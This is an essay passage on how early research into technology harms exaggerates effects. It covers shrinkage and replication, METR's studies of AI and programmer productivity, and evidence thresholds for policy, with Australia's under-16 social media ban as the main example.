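exaggeration ratio = average size of the significant estimates ÷ true effect

Suppose a technology lowers wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations (SD), and a study measures this effect with a standard error of 0.05 SD, meaning that chance typically moves the estimate about that far from the truth. A simple trial with 800 people in each of two groups has a standard error of this size. By convention, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 0.098 SD in this case, so an accurate estimate of 0.05 SD can't be significant. About 17% of such studies reach significance, and their estimates average about 0.125 SD, 2.5 times the true effect. About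 one in a hundred of these significant estimates has the wrong sign.

The other 83% of studies average about 0.035 SD, which is below the true effect, and many readers will take them to show that the technology has no effect. So one group of researchers reports a worrying harm and another reports none, when the actual harm is small.

The exaggeration shrinks as studies become more precise. When a study has an 80% chance of detecting the true effect, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12. Reaching that 80% chance for an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 people in each group. A sample that sounds large may still be too small for the effect being studied. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 Americans in which the most attractive parents were eight percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter first. Known influences on the sex of babies usually change the proportion of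 girls by about one percentage point. If the true difference were one point, a statistically significant result from this survey would be eight times too large on average and would have a 19% chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

Readers can't divide every early estimate by 2.5, because the ratio depends on the true effect, which nobody knows. Gelman and Carlin recommend guessing the true effect from outside evidence. Lakens (2025) points out that Gelman has since described these calculations as mainly rhetorical and not a method to use in practice.

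A more practical approach is to shrink each estimate according to how precise it is. If true effects in similar research scatter around zero with a typical size of *t*, and the study's standard error is *s*, then:

adjusted estimate = estimate × t² ÷ (t² + s²)

With *t* and *s* both 0.05, an estimate of 0.12 SD becomes 0.06. If the standard error *s* were 0.01 instead, the estimate would keep 96% of its size. The formula doesn't depend on whether a result was significant, so with both values at 0.05, a non-significant estimate of 0.04 SD becomes 0.02 rather than zero. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) applies a more elaborate version of this idea to medical trials. The typical trial in its data had a 13% chance of detecting the true effect, so a significant result would overstate that effect by a factor of about 2.9.

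The difficulty is choosing *t*. If one person expects social media's effects on teenagers to be around 0.20 SD and another expects 0.05, the first would keep 94% of the same estimate and the second would keep half. To use the formula, each side must at least state the effect it expected before it saw the study.

### What preregistration and large samples can't fix

Researchers who register their analysis in advance can't pick the most striking of the thousands of results that a specification curve would reveal. If they also publish whatever they find, readers no longer see only the significant estimates. Large samples reduce the standard error, and combining them with preregistration and full publication removes most of the exaggeration.

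Confounding and reverse causation can bias even a survey of a million teenagers. Findings can also become outdated as products change, and experiments may not resemble ordinary life. The UBI experiment replicated the large effect of an open conversation with a chatbot, but hidden persuasion in everyday conversations had only about a tenth of that effect.

### How much do effects shrink when others repeat the study?

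Replication projects, in which researchers repeat many published studies, give a rough idea of how much to discount findings on average. One of the largest, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo et al., 2026), retested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 social science journals between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new study found a significant effect in the same direction. The new study found no significant effect for 40% of the papers and a significant effect in the opposite direction for 10%.

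The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. For a comparison of two equal-sized groups, those correlations correspond to differences of roughly 0.5 and 0.2 standard deviations. The replications were large enough to detect effects of the original size almost every time, so small replication samples explain few of the failures. Earlier projects had found that about half of studies replicated, with effects about half as large as the originals.

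Correlations shrank much less when the replicators used existing datasets instead of collecting new data, with the median falling only from 0.13 to 0.10. This may be relevant to research on teenagers and social media, much of which relies on large existing surveys. A small correlation in one such survey may well reappear in the next, but the confounding may reappear too. Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its replication can share a design flaw.

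There is no reliable estimate of how often later work overturns early findings about technology. Tyner and colleagues sampled social science in general, and they retested only positive results, so their figures don't measure how often a finding of no harm fails. The replication rate also depended on the definition of success, ranging from 29% to 75% of papers across the 13 definitions they tried.

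If a new study of Facebook disagrees with one from 2008, the old result may have been wrong, or Facebook may have changed. Researchers can't recreate the conditions of 1995 to repeat HomeNet. Collecting famous cases doesn't show how often early findings are overturned either, because a finding that changes is more likely to become famous than one that holds up.

### A finding about AI that aged within a year

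METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised experiment in the first half of 2025 on whether AI makes programmers faster (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks on their own projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

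In August 2025 METR started a second experiment, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that this time the original developers finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took an estimated 4% less time (range 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It is hard to find people who will go without a technology once they depend on it. Researchers met a similar obstacle in 1998, when most of HomeNet's control group bought internet access for themselves.

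The 2025 result is probably out of date, because the tools have improved. It also covered only a few experts working on code they knew well. But the second experiment doesn't establish how much AI now helps, and programmers' own impressions are a poor substitute. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first experiment was finding a slowdown. The survey covered different people and measured value rather than speed, but METR itself suspects that such answers are too high.

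The old number can also stay in circulation after it has been revised. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review published in August, states that the follow-up left the estimate for the original developers essentially unchanged, but METR's own figures contradict this.

### Is research too slow to be useful?

A government can't always wait for better studies. Amy Orben argued in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) that societies have repeated the same mistake with novels, radio, television and smartphones. The public becomes alarmed about what a new technology is doing to children, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start over each time. By the time they have useful evidence, the technology is already widespread, and soon a newer one takes its place.

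Radio's harmlessness is no evidence that an app is safe, so this history is a poor reason to dismiss current worries, though people often cite it as one. Orben instead concluded from it that research needs to become faster and more cumulative.

*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) opens with the death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who killed herself in 2017. A coroner concluded that online content had contributed to her death, while scientists were still debating whether such content harms people at all. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, Orben and Matias argue that companies release products before testing them properly and leave the safety research to academics, who lack money and data. Strong evidence therefore arrives late or never, and companies use its absence to resist regulation.

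Orben and Matias's main proposal is a standard of "minimum viable evidence". Panels of experts, members of the public or affected communities would decide how much evidence of harm is enough to start testing remedies. If a company obstructed research or hid its own safety tests, the panel would require less evidence. They also want public registries where people can report harm, as drivers report faults in cars. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, an article about their work, adds that scientists alienate people with urgent problems by telling them to wait for more evidence.

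Lowering the threshold for secretive companies is a good idea, because a company can now benefit from keeping researchers out. The registries could help find rare harms that no trial could detect, but they wouldn't show how common those harms are. Reports would rise after every alarming news story, and people who weren't harmed would have no reason to file one.

Orben wants a lower threshold for starting to test interventions, which is a much more modest step than imposing one on a whole country.

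### The costs of acting too soon

Others worry more about acting on weak evidence. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) point out that scientific organisations have reached different conclusions about social media and adolescents and given governments different advice. According to UDLAP's *Translating Scientific Evidence into Effective Policies for Health and Technology*, a summary of their chapter, they warn that strict rules could deprive people of a platform's benefits but accept that doing nothing may allow harm to continue.

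Restrictions can do harm that is easy to overlook. A restriction applies to everyone, including a lonely teenager whose only friends are online. It can also lead politicians to believe they have dealt with teenage depression when its main causes lie elsewhere, as Odgers fears. And if the evidence for a restriction is later overturned, people may trust the next warning less, even if it is correct.

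### Australia's ban

Australia's parliament passed a law in November 2024 that requires certain platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. It took effect on 10 December 2025 and covers Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube and others. Companies face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

The evidence at the time was mixed. Most surveys couldn't separate cause from effect, most experiments had tested adults, and a year earlier the US National Academies had found too little evidence of a population-wide effect on adolescents' health. No one had evaluated a national age limit of this kind, because Australia's was the first. The evidence that children meet bullies and sexual predators online was stronger than the evidence about depression, and it didn't depend on the size of an average effect.

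So far the ban has changed behaviour very little. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the official evaluation, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before or around the start of the ban and again about three months after it started.

| Measure | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
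| Child agrees that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent is unaware that the child used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. The most common reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age.

Independent researchers reached similar conclusions. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*. Three months into the ban, more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, according to Bernama's *Australia's Social Media Ban For Under-16s Shows Limited Early Impact* (2026). eNCA's *Australia teen social media ban has little impact* (2026) reports that use hardly changed among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and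 15-year-olds, and rose among those 16 and over. The law may have had a small effect if the younger teenagers' use would otherwise have risen too, but the researchers found insufficient evidence of a substantial one.

A smaller study published in December compared 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026 with a group surveyed in February 2024. The two groups' daily social media use was similar, and 105 of the 136 had kept or created an account, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026).

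The number of closed accounts gives a very different impression. Social Media Today reports that platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million under-16s' accounts. That is more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so many were probably duplicates or unused.

These results show that the law was poorly enforced in its first months, but they provide almost no evidence about whether social media harms children. If leaving the restricted platforms improved a child's wellbeing by 0.20 SD, the fall of 4.4 percentage points in the share of children using them would raise average wellbeing by less than 0.01 SD, far too little for a survey of 803 children to detect. Critics who say the ban proves that social media was harmless would be making the same mistake as someone who judged internet access by comparing HomeNet's 94% with its 84%.

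The government blames the companies and, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026), compares the law to a minimum drinking age. The comparison has some merit, since a law that many people break can still change what they consider normal, and fewer children now think that everyone their age is on social media. But parents' awareness has fallen, which may do harm, because a child who hides an account may be less likely to tell a parent about a threatening message.

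### How much evidence is enough?

A government can make two mistakes: it can restrict something harmless, or leave something harmful alone. Call the cost of a needless restriction *N* and the cost of failing to act *F*. Acting is better on average when:

probability of harm > N ÷ (N + F)

If failing to restrict a harmful technology would be nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one, a 10% probability that the technology is harmful is enough to justify a restriction. The threshold rises to 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and to 75% if the needless restriction would be three times as bad. A conventional test of statistical significance doesn't account for how bad either mistake would be, so its result is a poor reason to pass a law or to do nothing.

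Weak enforcement can also raise the threshold for acting. Suppose a restriction imposes a burden of 1 unit and would prevent 10 units of harm if the harm is real. It is worth adopting if the chance that the harm is real is above 10%. If weak enforcement means that it prevents only 2 units, the threshold rises to 50%. Australia's restriction may have become less of a burden too, since most children kept their access, but companies still have to check ages and some users still have to upload a photograph or an identity document.

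Being able to reverse a measure can lower the probability of harm needed to justify it. Suppose a needless restriction and a neglected harm would each do 1 unit of damage a year for ten years. Acting is then justified if the probability of harm is above 50%. If a review would end a needless restriction after two years, the restriction would do only 2 units of damage, and the threshold would fall to about 17%. However, a government can also reverse a decision to wait. If it would act after two years on better evidence, waiting would also do only 2 units of damage, and the threshold would return to 50%. Reversibility therefore favours early action mainly when delay does permanent damage, or when acting produces evidence that waiting would not.

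Both conditions support low-risk trials of the kind Orben and Matias want. For example, a platform could turn off night-time notifications for a random half of its teenage users for one school term. If the change turned out to be a mistake, it would do very little harm and the platform could undo it in a day. The result would be informative whether or not the change helped. Even a fairly low probability that the notifications are harmful would justify such a trial.

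A national ban should have to meet a higher standard. Australia can repeal its law and must hold an independent review within two years of it taking effect, but repeal will become harder as companies build age checks and other countries copy the policy. The law also took effect everywhere at once, which left researchers without a comparable group of children not covered by the ban. Countries considering similar bans, such as New Zealand, could learn much more by introducing them in some regions a year before others.

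Australia may still have been right to act. Someone who gives great weight to preventing the sexual exploitation of children, and little to 14-year-olds losing TikTok, could reasonably support the ban on the evidence available in 2024. That person should still say what would count as failure. The University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) quotes Luke Wolfenden, one of Barnes's co-authors, as saying that effects on wellbeing take time to appear. He is probably right, but people can use that argument to excuse a failing policy for years. eSafety plans further surveys at 12 and 24 months. Before the results arrive, the government could state how far children's use must fall for the ban to have had a fair test, and how much improvement it would then expect.
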